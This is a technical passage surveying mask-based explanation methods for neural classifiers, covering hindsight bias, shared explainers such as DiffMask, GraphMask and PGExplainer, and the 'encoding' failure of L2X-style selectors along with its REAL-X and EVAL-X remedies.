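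Sufficiency changed much less on the other four datasets in the main comparison. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on all five, by up to 24 points. Some of these changes may reflect real differences between the models, since training on masked text changes more than how a model responds to blanks.

### Equally good answers

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives the clearest count of non-unique optima. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) had divided images into 49 patches and defined a minimal sufficient explanation as a minimal region that keeps the classifier's confidence high. The 2021 paper set the threshold at 90% of the original confidence and searched 5,000 photographs. About 30% had more than one such explanation, even though any two could share at most one patch, and allowing more overlap could only raise that percentage.

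For these photographs, running the same method from different starting points may identify different parts of the object, and both results may be right. A reader who sees only one result could conclude that the other part was unimportant. In text, Feng and colleagues often found that an input had several reduced versions tied for shortest.

Sufficient regions can also be fragile, because a region may be sufficient only against one exact background. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, a classifier labels both a full picture and a small region of it "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the picture to the region changes the label to "adolescent newt".

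### Remedies that keep the separate search

Fong and Vedaldi addressed adversarial artifacts by making masks smooth. They optimized a coarse 28 × 28 mask, enlarged it and penalized rough edges. They also shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step so that the solution couldn't depend on exact alignment. To check the finished masks, they simplified them and applied them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of deletion. The class scores dropped quickly with each kind, although the search had used only blur.

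Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, built the fixed-area version of this method. For each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, they found the smooth mask with the highest class score, then took the smallest area that matched the score of the full image. For 98.45% of the images, the score never fell as the area grew to that size. They optimized a new mask for each area instead of adding pixels to an old one, so this result doesn't contradict the ladybug example. Fixing the area doesn't address hindsight bias, because the method still looks for the smallest region that matches the full image's score. For a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole.

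*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask further, to a region bounded by a single smooth outline with a few parameters. Searches started from nine different points in an image all settled on the same object, with small differences in the boundary. This suggests that the optimizer is stable, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation is unique, because a method limited to one rounded region can't represent evidence scattered over several places.

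The evidence on faithfulness is weak. On 100 ImageNet images, a score based on removing the highlighted regions was close to zero for both methods. With one classifier, it was 0.045 for the outlines and −0.052 for the older smooth masks, but with another it was 0.050 for the outlines and 0.091 for the masks.

**Training the target model on masked inputs** addresses the out-of-distribution problem most directly. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training text, with the original label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Jain and colleagues got a similar benefit for ResNet-50 by hiding half the patches during training. They also found that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, hardly need this training if the removed patches are left out of the set. But a patch can only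 be fully kept or fully left out, so this approach doesn't work with gradient descent on a graded mask.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs, whereas Hase and colleagues trained the model to keep its answer. Fine-tuning for uncertainty barely changed accuracy on full inputs, but the average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. In one example, the reduced question was "did" before fine-tuning and "spend Astor money on ?" afterward. How much evidence a model appears to need therefore depends partly on how its developers decided it should treat reduced inputs. With either kind of training, the explanation describes the retrained model.

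Retraining can also be used to test explanations. The standard test removes the highest-ranked features, retrains the model and looks for a drop in accuracy. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) shows that this can underrate good explanations, because features that counted against the predicted class stay in the image and help the retrained model identify that class. The paper proposes keeping the top features instead and fine-tuning only the model's last layer, which can be about 100 times faster than full retraining. This tests whether the chosen features are informative to a slightly adapted model. It can't detect hindsight bias, because even a single feature that counts toward the predicted class is informative.

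Filling the hidden parts of an input with plausible content should keep the input in distribution and, in principle, reduce hindsight bias. If a fair coin toss replaces each hidden vote on the ballot, keeping one yes-vote preserves the answer only half the time and keeping three preserves it 88% of the time, so a search that required 95% would keep all four. The results so far are poor. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Averaging over replacement words proposed by a language model often lost over 10 points more accuracy than the best method, while a plain mask symbol was among the two best. The proposed words may have added evidence of their own. Cai and colleagues add that using a generative model reduces precise control over what changes.

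Restarting the search reduces the risk of a poor local optimum. The best method that Hase and colleagues tested runs ten parallel searches from random starting points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about documents, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8, against 55.8 for random search with the same number of passes. But it keeps only the best result. To deal with non-unique optima, the user has to report all the distinct solutions of similar quality together. More runs also make the search more likely to find out-of-distribution exploits, unless something else rules them out.

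*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* adds a loss term that penalizes leaving evidence for the class outside the mask. If the model's score tracks the margin between yes and no, and the size penalty is small, this term makes the search keep all four yes-votes. The search never keeps a no-vote, because no-votes lower the score that the mask is supposed to preserve.

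Hindsight bias therefore remains to some degree after all these remedies. Even requiring the mask to preserve the exact margin isn't enough, because two yes-votes alone have the same margin as four against two. The mask must keep all six votes only if it has to preserve the model's internal tallies, four and two. Karimzadeh and colleagues come closer to this by matching the classifier's internal representation of the image instead of its final label, but they don't test whether this reduces hindsight bias. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute the bias partly to look-ahead and propose judging each part using only what the model had computed when it processed that part.

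## Whether sharing one explainer across examples prevents these failures

De Cao and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a shared explainer can avoid hindsight bias. Because the same explainer has to work for thousands of examples, it can't tailor its mask to one of them. Their explainer also scores each part using only what the target model had computed by the time it processed that part, so it can't use the final prediction to identify dispensable parts. It therefore has to keep everything the model could not yet have discarded.

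The first premise is about sharing and the second is about information, and neither implies the other.

### Sharing and information on a ballot

Suppose the vote-counting model has a gate on each vote that keeps or drops it, and the gates must preserve the answer with as few votes as possible. The model answers "no" on an empty ballot. If each gate receives only its own vote and the same rule must work for every ballot, there are four possible rules. Keeping neither kind of vote, or only the no-votes, turns every "yes" into a "no". Keeping only the yes-votes turns a "no" into a "yes" whenever the ballot has at least one yes-vote. Only keeping both kinds always preserves the answer, and that rule is also faithful because the model counts every vote.

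Other combinations of sharing and information give different masks. Each cell below gives the share of votes kept, first on a ballot with four yes-votes and two no-votes, then on one with two yes-votes and four no-votes. A faithful mask keeps every vote, so its share is always 1.

| What each gate receives | Rule fitted to one ballot | Rule shared across ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vote | 2/3, 0 | 1, 1 |
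| Its own vote and the final answer | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| The whole ballot | 1/6, 0 | 1/6, 0 |

In this example, hindsight bias disappears only if all ballots share one rule and the gates can neither receive the answer nor compute it. If a rule is fitted to a single ballot, the fitting procedure gets the answer from the loss and builds it into the rule, even when the gates don't receive it. If the rule is shared but the gates receive the whole ballot, they can compute the answer from it. The single rule "if the answer is yes, keep the first yes-vote" then produces erasure's mask on every ballot.

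The same two restrictions can also make an explanation too large. Suppose some ballots include a vote from the chair. The model outputs the chair's vote if there is one and otherwise uses the ordinary votes. A shared gate that receives only the vote it is gating must keep every ordinary vote, because its input doesn't show whether the chair voted. On a ballot with the chair's vote and five others, it keeps all six although the model used only one, so its precision is 1/6.

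### DiffMask step by step

To explain a sentence, DiffMask runs the target model once on the unaltered text and stores each word's hidden state (the vector that represents it) at every layer. Each layer has its own small classifier with one hidden layer. The classifier takes a word's original vector and its hidden state at that layer, and outputs a vote v, where 0 means drop. The mask value of word i at depth ℓ is the product of the votes so far:

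zᵢ = vᵢ(0) × vᵢ(1) × … × vᵢ(ℓ)

A single vote to drop a word is therefore enough to drop it. DiffMask replaces the dropped words with a learned vector, the same one for every sentence, and reruns the target model to check whether the output has changed.

A hard choice between 0 and 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so during training DiffMask draws each vote at random from a smooth distribution called the Hard Concrete:

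s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / 0.2)
v = max(0, 1.2s − 0.2)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into that range, and γ is the classifier's output. The second line stretches the distribution slightly below zero and sets negative values to 0, so some draws are exactly 0. This happens 42% of the time at γ = 0 but only about 0.5% of the time near γ = 5, where training starts, so DiffMask begins by keeping nearly everything. The exact zeros matter because even a tiny nonzero value could leak information about the word. After training, a word's score is the probability that its gate is not zero.

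De Cao and colleagues keep the output within the fixed tolerance by turning the constraint into a penalty. During training, they raise the penalty's weight while the masked outputs exceed the tolerance and lower it when they don't. The objective is the same as erasure's, summed over a dataset, so any protection against hindsight bias has to come from the explainer's form and inputs.

### Counting digits

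De Cao and colleagues checked DiffMask on a network that receives up to ten digits and a query naming the two to compare. One layer combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer then reads the results in order. The researchers limited the states between the two layers to two dimensions so they could plot them. A straight line separated the queried digits from the rest, so the first layer must have been filtering and the second counting. The correct explanation at this point in the network gives equal credit to every queried digit and none to the others.

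DiffMask had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.00 from this ground truth, where zero means the distributions are identical. Exact erasure and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input goes from blank to complete, both had divergences of 0.27. Two methods that inject noise and run a separate optimization for each example had divergences of 0.18 and 0.24.

The masks also depended on which layer DiffMask used. It kept every digit when it used only the digits' own vectors, which the network had not yet combined with the query, but kept only the queried digits when it used the next layer's states. The explainer was shared across examples in both cases, so the difference came from the information in its input.

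A 24-layer question-answering model followed the same pattern. DiffMask needed 13 to 16 layers before it could drop the name of an irrelevant hotel, and at higher layers it dropped over 95% of the words while almost always preserving the answer. By then the hidden states may largely contain the answer, so the explainer could use it when judging the original words. Masks can only shrink with depth, because the votes are multiplied, but the design doesn't determine how far they shrink.

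To test amortization, De Cao and colleagues ran their method without it on a sentiment classifier and showed the result for one sentence. The optimization masked every hidden state at every layer. They attribute this to the blank, which was now learned for that sentence alone and so can restore its prediction without any information from the words. When they also stopped learning the blank, the masks had no meaningful pattern. They did not include a control that fits the mask to one sentence but uses the blank learned from the whole dataset, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the mask and how much from the blank.

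### Counting colored edges

GraphMask applies the same idea to graph neural networks, which take in nodes connected by edges. At each layer, every node receives a message along each of its edges and updates its state. GraphMask decides, for every edge at every layer, whether a learned baseline can replace the message:

z = g(hᵤ, hᵥ, m)

where m is the message and hᵤ and hᵥ are the states of the two nodes before it arrives. Deleting the message would be riskier, because these networks can become unstable when a node has far fewer neighbors than usual. The gates and the constrained objective are essentially those of DiffMask.

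Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared it with GNNExplainer, a per-instance method that Ying and colleagues published in 2019. GNNExplainer fits graded masks over edges and node features to one example by gradient descent. It maximizes the mutual information between the prediction Y and the kept subgraph S:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant for a fixed target model, so in practice the method makes the prediction from the subgraph match the original prediction, with penalties for the subgraph's size and for undecided edges. This method is a relaxed form of erasure, so it should share erasure's bias.

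The scores below are for the task of comparing two edge colors, where the correct explanation is every edge of either color. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask without amortization | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
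| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The rise from 41.2 to 99.4 is the best evidence for the regularization argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use "amortisation" to mean both training one gate network on many examples and giving it no look-ahead. Their version without amortization drops the gate network and fits a free value for each edge, since they considered it wasteful to train a network on a single example. The comparison therefore moves from the bottom left cell of the ballot table to the top right.

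The task also suits GraphMask. The target model has one layer, so a gate's inputs reveal the query and the color of the edge but no counts. The gate can therefore distinguish only edges of the first queried color, edges of the second, and all others. A rule either keeps or drops each kind, which gives eight possible rules. The ground truth is the rule that keeps the fewest edges while preserving every answer, and a well-trained gate is very unlikely to miss it. The task doesn't test GraphMask on a model that uses an edge only when some other edge is absent.

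Two other rows suggest that the objective also matters. Integrated gradients reached 90.8 without a trained explainer and with full access to the output. It avoids hindsight bias because it doesn't search for a smallest sufficient subset. But it isn't a dependable alternative, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues helped it by choosing the cutoff that maximized F1 on validation data, and it did no better than erasure on the digit task.

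*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) presents the information bottleneck method in a per-instance and a shared version. The shared version takes its input from layers above the one it masks, which De Cao and colleagues say makes it prone to hindsight bias. If they are right, sharing alone does not prevent that bias. But neither De Cao's group nor Schlichtkrull's tested the shared version as designed. De Cao and colleagues optimized the bottleneck on single examples in their digit and question-answering experiments, while Schlichtkrull and colleagues used the shared version on graphs but removed its access to higher layers. That version was shared and could not look ahead, yet it scored only 52.6, so its graded gates, noise and different penalty evidently mattered too.

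### A check on a real model

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had no ground truth for a three-layer graph network that answers questions from several documents, so they used a coarser check. They removed all the edges in one layer at a time, measured the loss of accuracy, and compared this with how much credit each method gave each layer. The second row below shows their accuracy losses as shares.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
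|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost without the layer's edges (points) | 25.9 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Share of the three losses | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| GraphMask | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| GraphMask without amortization | 0.4% | 8.6% | 91.0% |

GraphMask's shares are close to the measured ones, while both per-instance searches produce nearly the reverse. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's output by hand and found that it mostly kept top-layer edges pointing at the predicted answer, which are enough to reproduce that answer once it is known.

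The match is less conclusive than it looks, because the number of edges kept in a layer does not measure the layer's importance. A few edges can carry most of the evidence. The removal test may also exaggerate the bottom layer's role. In another experiment, the researchers masked every edge in all three layers, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 45.2%. Removing only the bottom layer's edges lowered it to 33.1%, probably because masking substituted learned baselines for the edges, while removal gave the model an out-of-distribution input.

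GraphMask did pick up some differences between examples. Coreference edges link different mentions of the same thing, and 32.4% of those in the dataset duplicate edges that link identical strings. Among the coreference edges that GraphMask kept, only 2.3% did. The researchers conclude that the model uses coreference only in harder cases, where string matching fails. An earlier test that removed all coreference edges at once had suggested that they hardly mattered. A shared rule can therefore reveal what is specific to an example, if the local states contain that information.

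### Separating sharing from look-ahead

A cleaner experiment would change only sharing and look-ahead, keeping the target model, the objective, the type of gate and the blank fixed. Researchers would train a shared explainer twice, once on the states available when the model processes each part and once with the later layers and the final prediction added. They would then fit the same explainer network to individual examples, again with each set of inputs. The tasks would need known ground truth, and at least one should resemble the ballot with a chair, where a part's relevance depends on the others. If sharing alone prevents hindsight bias, both shared explainers should recover the evidence that erasure omits. Based on the ballot table, only the shared explainer without look-ahead should recover it.

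Schulz and colleagues ran part of this experiment on image classifiers. Their method replaces some of the signal r at an intermediate layer with noise ε that has the same mean and variance:

z = λr + (1 − λ)ε

The Per-Sample Bottleneck and the Readout Bottleneck both choose λ for each activation to minimize the classification error plus β times the information that gets through. The Per-Sample Bottleneck finds λ with ten gradient steps on a single image. The Readout Bottleneck trains a small network on the whole training set to predict λ from activations at several depths. Both use information from the later layers, so they differ mainly in whether one explainer is shared across images.

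| Test (higher is better) | Per-Sample | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Object location, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.484 |
| Object location, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.437 |
| Removal test, ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| Removal test, VGG-16 | 0.582 | 0.490 |

The location test measures how many of the highest-scored pixels fall inside a box drawn around the object. The removal test replaces square tiles of the image, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and compares how much the class score drops in each case. Schulz and colleagues recommend the Per-Sample version. Its masks tended to form a grid because some layers skip part of their input, but blurring the mask during optimization removed the pattern without sharing an explainer across examples.

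When both versions had access to the later layers, sharing made the scores worse. But neither test detects hindsight bias reliably, because a mask that keeps one strong cue and omits another can pass both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the Per-Sample version may discard evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class. They also note that a region with a score of zero is unnecessary for the prediction, although the network may still use it when there is no noise.

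### Trained maskers for images

The other half of the experiment still shares one explainer across examples but varies the information it receives. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained masking networks for a ResNet-50 classifier and changed which of the classifier's five blocks of layers supplied the masker's input. They measured localization error, the percentage of images for which the mask gives a wrong box around the object.

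| Input to the masker | Average mask value | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (earliest) | 84.0% | 48.2 |
| Block 3 | 51.6% | 43.9 |
| Block 5 (latest) | 40.9% | 37.9 |
| Blocks 4 and 5 | 37.8% | 36.1 |

With the earliest features, the masker kept 84% of the image and located objects only slightly better than a mask that keeps everything, which has an error of 50.9. This fits the last step of the regularization argument, that an explainer without look-ahead keeps what the model could not yet discard, but a mask that keeps so much of the image explains little. However, when Phang and colleagues also trained the classifier on masked images, the masker that used block 1 collapsed and kept only 0.8%.

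Sharing a masker across images did not rule out adversarial masks either. Phang and colleagues warn that a masker trained against one fixed classifier can learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, and the objectives that only removed evidence worked very badly in that setting. Training on many images doesn't discourage an exploit that works on most of them, because the exploit also lowers the average loss. To address this, they kept training the classifier and trained the masker against a pool of the classifier's past versions. They caution that the resulting masks show what any such classifier might use and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

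This classifier-agnostic masker needed surprisingly little data. With ten images from each of 1,000 classes, its localization error was 38.5, only 0.7 points higher than after equally short training on all the images. Full training lowered it to 35.8. Training on 125 images from each of only 100 classes gave a worse result than ten per class, despite using more images in total. The masker apparently learns a simple rule, which the regularization argument depends on, but localization error can't show whether that rule reflects what the classifier uses or just where objects usually are.

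The same problem affects a comparison with per-image search. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained an explainer for two classifiers on two sets of photographs and compared it with extremal perturbations, the fixed-area search by Fong and colleagues. Measured against hand-drawn object outlines, the trained explainer labeled more pixels correctly in all four settings (for example, 74.6% against 63.9% for VGG-16 on the VOC-2007 photographs), but its masks overlapped the objects better in only two. Another per-image search, iGOS++, did better than the trained explainer in every setting on a score that rewards small masks for preserving the class.

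Pixel accuracy is a poor measure because most pixels are background. On the COCO photographs, an empty mask is 70.4% accurate, which is better than every method compared. Stalder and colleagues also trained their explainer on the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions, which rewards it for finding the object whether or not the classifier relied on it. The explainer still highlighted the tracks in a picture of a train, as the other methods did. Most training images of trains show tracks, so the shortcut is common enough for a shared explainer to learn.

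### PGExplainer and its replications

The best-known shared explainer for graph networks is PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). It starts from GNNExplainer's objective but trains one network to score every edge from the target model's final-layer states for the two nodes it connects. PGExplainer therefore combines sharing with look-ahead. Luo and colleagues argue that an explainer trained on many examples gains a global view of the target model, which a search on one example lacks. They don't present PGExplainer as a cure for hindsight bias.

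In the paper that introduced PGExplainer, its explanations had an AUC up to 24.7% higher than those of the best earlier method for models that classify whole graphs, and up to 13.0% higher for models that classify nodes. AUC here is the probability that a method scores an edge in the correct explanation above an edge outside it. In a molecule that causes mutations, PGExplainer found both nitro groups (NO₂), while GNNExplainer highlighted part of one group and the carbon rings, which also occur in harmless molecules.

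This suggests that sharing can help even with look-ahead, but the tests favored a shared explainer. Luo and colleagues built most of their datasets by attaching copies of the same few shapes, such as a five-node "house", to random graphs. Each example therefore had few features of its own, and averaging could remove noise while losing almost no information. The shapes determine the correct label, but the target model may have used only part of a shape, or something correlated with it. The methods also differ in more than sharing. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that PGExplainer explains only the structure of the graph, whereas GNNExplainer also selects node features.

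Later work has found PGExplainer unreliable. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reproduced another method that depends on PGExplainer's output and found that the quality of PGExplainer's explanations was highly sensitive to the random seed and training settings. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) used PGExplainer as a baseline on ten datasets with two types of graph network. Its fidelity scores, where higher is better, ranged from −4.4 to 25.0, and three of the twenty were negative. That paper proposes a competing explainer, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own method, but the sensitivity to seeds would explain much of the spread.

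Shared explainers are not always this unstable. Across five seeds on the question-answering network, GraphMask's decisions about individual edges agreed at 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DiffMask's scores on a sentiment classifier had a standard deviation of 0.05. Still, an unlucky training run can spoil every explanation a shared explainer produces, whereas an unlucky per-instance search spoils only one. Comparing explanations from the same trained explainer won't reveal the problem, because they all depend on the same run.

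## Trained selectors that reveal the answer instead of the evidence

DiffMask, GraphMask and PGExplainer test a mask by running the target model on the masked input, which may be out of distribution. Another family of amortized explainers avoids this problem by training a new network to predict the label from masked inputs. But that network can learn to infer the label from which features the mask keeps, regardless of their values, a failure researchers call "encoding".

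### A selector and a predictor

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which looks for the k features of each input that carry the most information about the target model's output. It uses two networks. The selector receives the whole input and gives every feature a weight, from which L2X draws a mask s with at most k ones. The predictor receives the features that the mask keeps, with zeros in place of the others, and outputs a probability q for each class. Training adjusts both networks together to maximize the average of

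log q(y | s ⊙ x)

where ⊙ multiplies each feature by its mask value and y is a class drawn from the target model's output. Like DiffMask, L2X softens the hard choice during training. It makes k random draws from a smoothed distribution and gives each feature the largest value it got in any draw. After training, the explanation is the k features with the largest weights.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) lets the number of features shown vary. Its selector shows each feature with its own probability, and each feature shown adds a penalty λ to the loss. A third network, the baseline, predicts the label from the full input. It makes the selector's gradients less noisy but doesn't change which selector is best.

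L2X's first results looked strong. When a sentiment classifier was given only the ten words L2X selected from a film review, it gave the same answer as it had for the full review over 90% of the time. People who read only those ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of 500 reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole review.

L2X uses a predictor, separate from the target model, to approximate P(y | x_S), the probability of each class given only the values of the features in a subset S. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the information-theoretic interpretation of L2X holds only if the predictor's output equals this probability. A predictor trained on the selector's masks can predict the class more accurately than P(y | x_S), because it learns from which features the selector showed as well as from their values.

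### One pixel per class

Suppose the inputs are images of 784 pixels in ten equally common classes, and the first ten pixels, in one corner, are black in every image. The selector sees the whole image and classifies it correctly. If the class is c, it shows the predictor pixel c and replaces the other 783 pixels with a special mask symbol. The predictor always receives one black pixel, but it can learn that a black pixel in position 7 means class 7. It can therefore reach 100% accuracy, although the pixel's value alone would give only 10%.

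Training favors this code over a real explanation. If the objective subtracts 0.01 for each pixel shown, the code, which shows one pixel, scores log 1 − 0.01 = −0.01. A selector that shows 50 pixels of the object's outline, enough to identify every image with certainty, scores log 1 − 0.50 = −0.50.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this preference is general. Their first lemma states that when a selector and predictor are trained jointly, the selector shows the predictor at most one feature at the optimum. The lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with the number of features shown.

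The proof is based on counting masks. To identify one of K classes, the predictor needs log₂ K bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits. When the number of features D is at least K, each class can have its own one-feature mask, so some selector and predictor can classify perfectly using one feature per input. Selecting more features increases the penalty without improving prediction.

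The argument also applies when labels are uncertain, because each mask can encode a different set of class probabilities. Masks that select at most two of the 784 pixels can encode 307,721 such sets.

A lemma about the optimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, but L2X came close on the MNIST digits. It classified 96.0% of the test images correctly from one pixel each, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier that used all 784 pixels.

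### Features that decide which others matter

The second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features are relevant, which Jethani and colleagues call control-flow features. In their example, a patient has chest pain. If the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and then show the predictor only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer whether the level is abnormal from which image it receives, so showing the level as well would add a penalty without improving accuracy.

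The lemma assumes that the label comes from a decision tree in which every leaf uses a different set of features. The proof compares a selector that shows every feature on the path through the tree with one that shows only the features at the leaf. Both allow the same accuracy, because the set of features shown identifies the leaf, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. A doctor who read the second selector's explanations would conclude that troponin had played no part.

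This omission is harder to notice than a one-pixel code. The features shown are relevant, and a reader would probably find the explanation sensible.

### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues prevent such codes by training the predictor on masks chosen independently of the input. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, and the predictor learns to predict the label from the features that remain. The mask therefore carries no information about the label, and the best possible predictor outputs P(y | x_R) for every subset R of the features.

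Jethani and colleagues use this idea in two ways. EVAL-X is a separate network, trained on random masks, that evaluates finished explanations from any method. For the ten-class code, an ideal EVAL-X would have an accuracy of 10%. REAL-X is an explainer whose predictor trains on random masks. Its selector learns to maximize that predictor's log-probability for the label, minus a penalty for each feature shown. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn to read a code from them. They also built BASE-X, a control with the same optimizer and type of penalty as REAL-X, but with a predictor trained jointly with the selector.

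The MNIST results below are for 10,000 test images.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what one would get by labeling every image "1", the most common digit. Limiting L2X to one pixel made a low figure inevitable, because no single pixel can identify a digit. The gap between 96.0% and 11.4% is the sign of encoding. The tuning rule contributed to this gap. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full classifier's, and a method that encodes can meet this rule with almost no pixels.

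BASE-X is the best comparison for REAL-X because they differ mainly in how the predictor is trained. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s. INVASE instead selected much the same pixels for every digit. A mask that never changed couldn't encode anything, so the drop for INVASE must come from the remaining differences between its masks or from errors in EVAL-X.

REAL-X also lost 7.1 points. Its predictor and EVAL-X estimate the same probabilities, so the two accuracies would be equal if both estimates were exact. The selector had probably learned to exploit the predictor's errors, much as a per-instance search exploits the errors of a target model.

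EVAL-X may be least reliable for the small masks that people most want to test. It trains on masks that keep each of 784 pixels with probability one half, which leaves about 392 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14. In practice it never trains on a mask of one pixel, or even a hundred, so such masks are out of distribution. Jethani and colleagues checked its estimates on synthetic data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X underestimated the AUROC by at most 0.027, and REAL-X stayed first on all three datasets. But with only 11 features, every subset turns up often in training, so this check doesn't show how EVAL-X performs on masks it never trained on.

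The same synthetic data tested the second lemma. The sign of the eleventh feature, the control-flow feature, decides which of two groups of the other ten features determines the label. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test examples in which each method showed it.

| | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
| Dataset 2 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 100.0 |
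| Dataset 3 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 100.0 |

In theory, the jointly trained methods should never select the control-flow feature. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to L2X being allowed to select more features than it needed. The third dataset fits the second explanation, because each group there has four features and L2X could select five. REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature, but it also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

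EVAL-X scores hardly reflected the omissions. On the third dataset, INVASE left out the control-flow feature in 62.4% of examples, yet its AUROC under EVAL-X was 0.868, compared with 0.873 for REAL-X.

The last experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, so both were close to guessing under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 of the test X-rays by whether the regions each had selected were enough for a diagnosis. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are useful because encoding hides the evidence from the reader, and an expert can notice when it is missing. But there were only two raters, and human judgment is generally poor evidence of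 faithfulness.

### Why retraining an evaluator doesn't reveal the code

Testing an explanation by retraining a model on the altered inputs avoids the out-of-distribution problem, but the new model can also learn the code the selector uses to reveal the answer.

The code's score depends on whether the test keeps or removes the selected features. In the ten-class example, an evaluator trained on the selected pixels receives the same data as the original predictor. It learns the same rule and reaches 100% accuracy, so the code gets a perfect score. The standard retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the selected features and measures how much accuracy drops after retraining. This code would score badly under ROAR because removing one corner pixel leaves the digit intact.

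However, ROAR does not detect when an explanation omits control-flow features. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) demonstrate this in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* with an input of three random bits, a, b and c. The label y equals a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 when c is 0. The selector shows a in the first case and b in the second, and never shows c. Removing the bit it shows leaves c and the irrelevant bit, which together carry no information about y. ROAR therefore gives the explanation the best possible score, even though it omits c.

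Cai and colleagues compared ROAR with their alternative, which keeps the top features, on three image datasets. With 90% of pixels removed, ROAR rated three gradient-based methods worse than random deletion on every dataset, while the keeping version ranked integrated gradients first each time. They didn't test trained selectors, which can fool the keeping version, but not ROAR, by encoding the answer in the positions of the features they keep. Fine-tuning only the evaluator's last layer limits what it can learn but doesn't rule this out.

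### Encoding without a trained selector

Puli and colleagues give a definition of encoding that doesn't mention networks or training. Let v be the set of features shown, x_v their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the method chooses v. An explanation method encodes if, with some positive probability, it produces an explanation for which

y depends on E_v, given x_v

Knowing that the method chose these features reveals something about the label that their values don't. In the three-bit example, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7 given only that a = 1. If the selector has chosen to show a = 1, the probability is 0.9, because the choice reveals that c is 1.

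Encoding occurs only when the values shown don't determine whether the method would choose those features, and the choice adds information about the label beyond what those values provide. A method that always shows the same features or chooses features at random doesn't encode. When a non-encoding explanation predicts the label well, it does so because of the values the reader can see.

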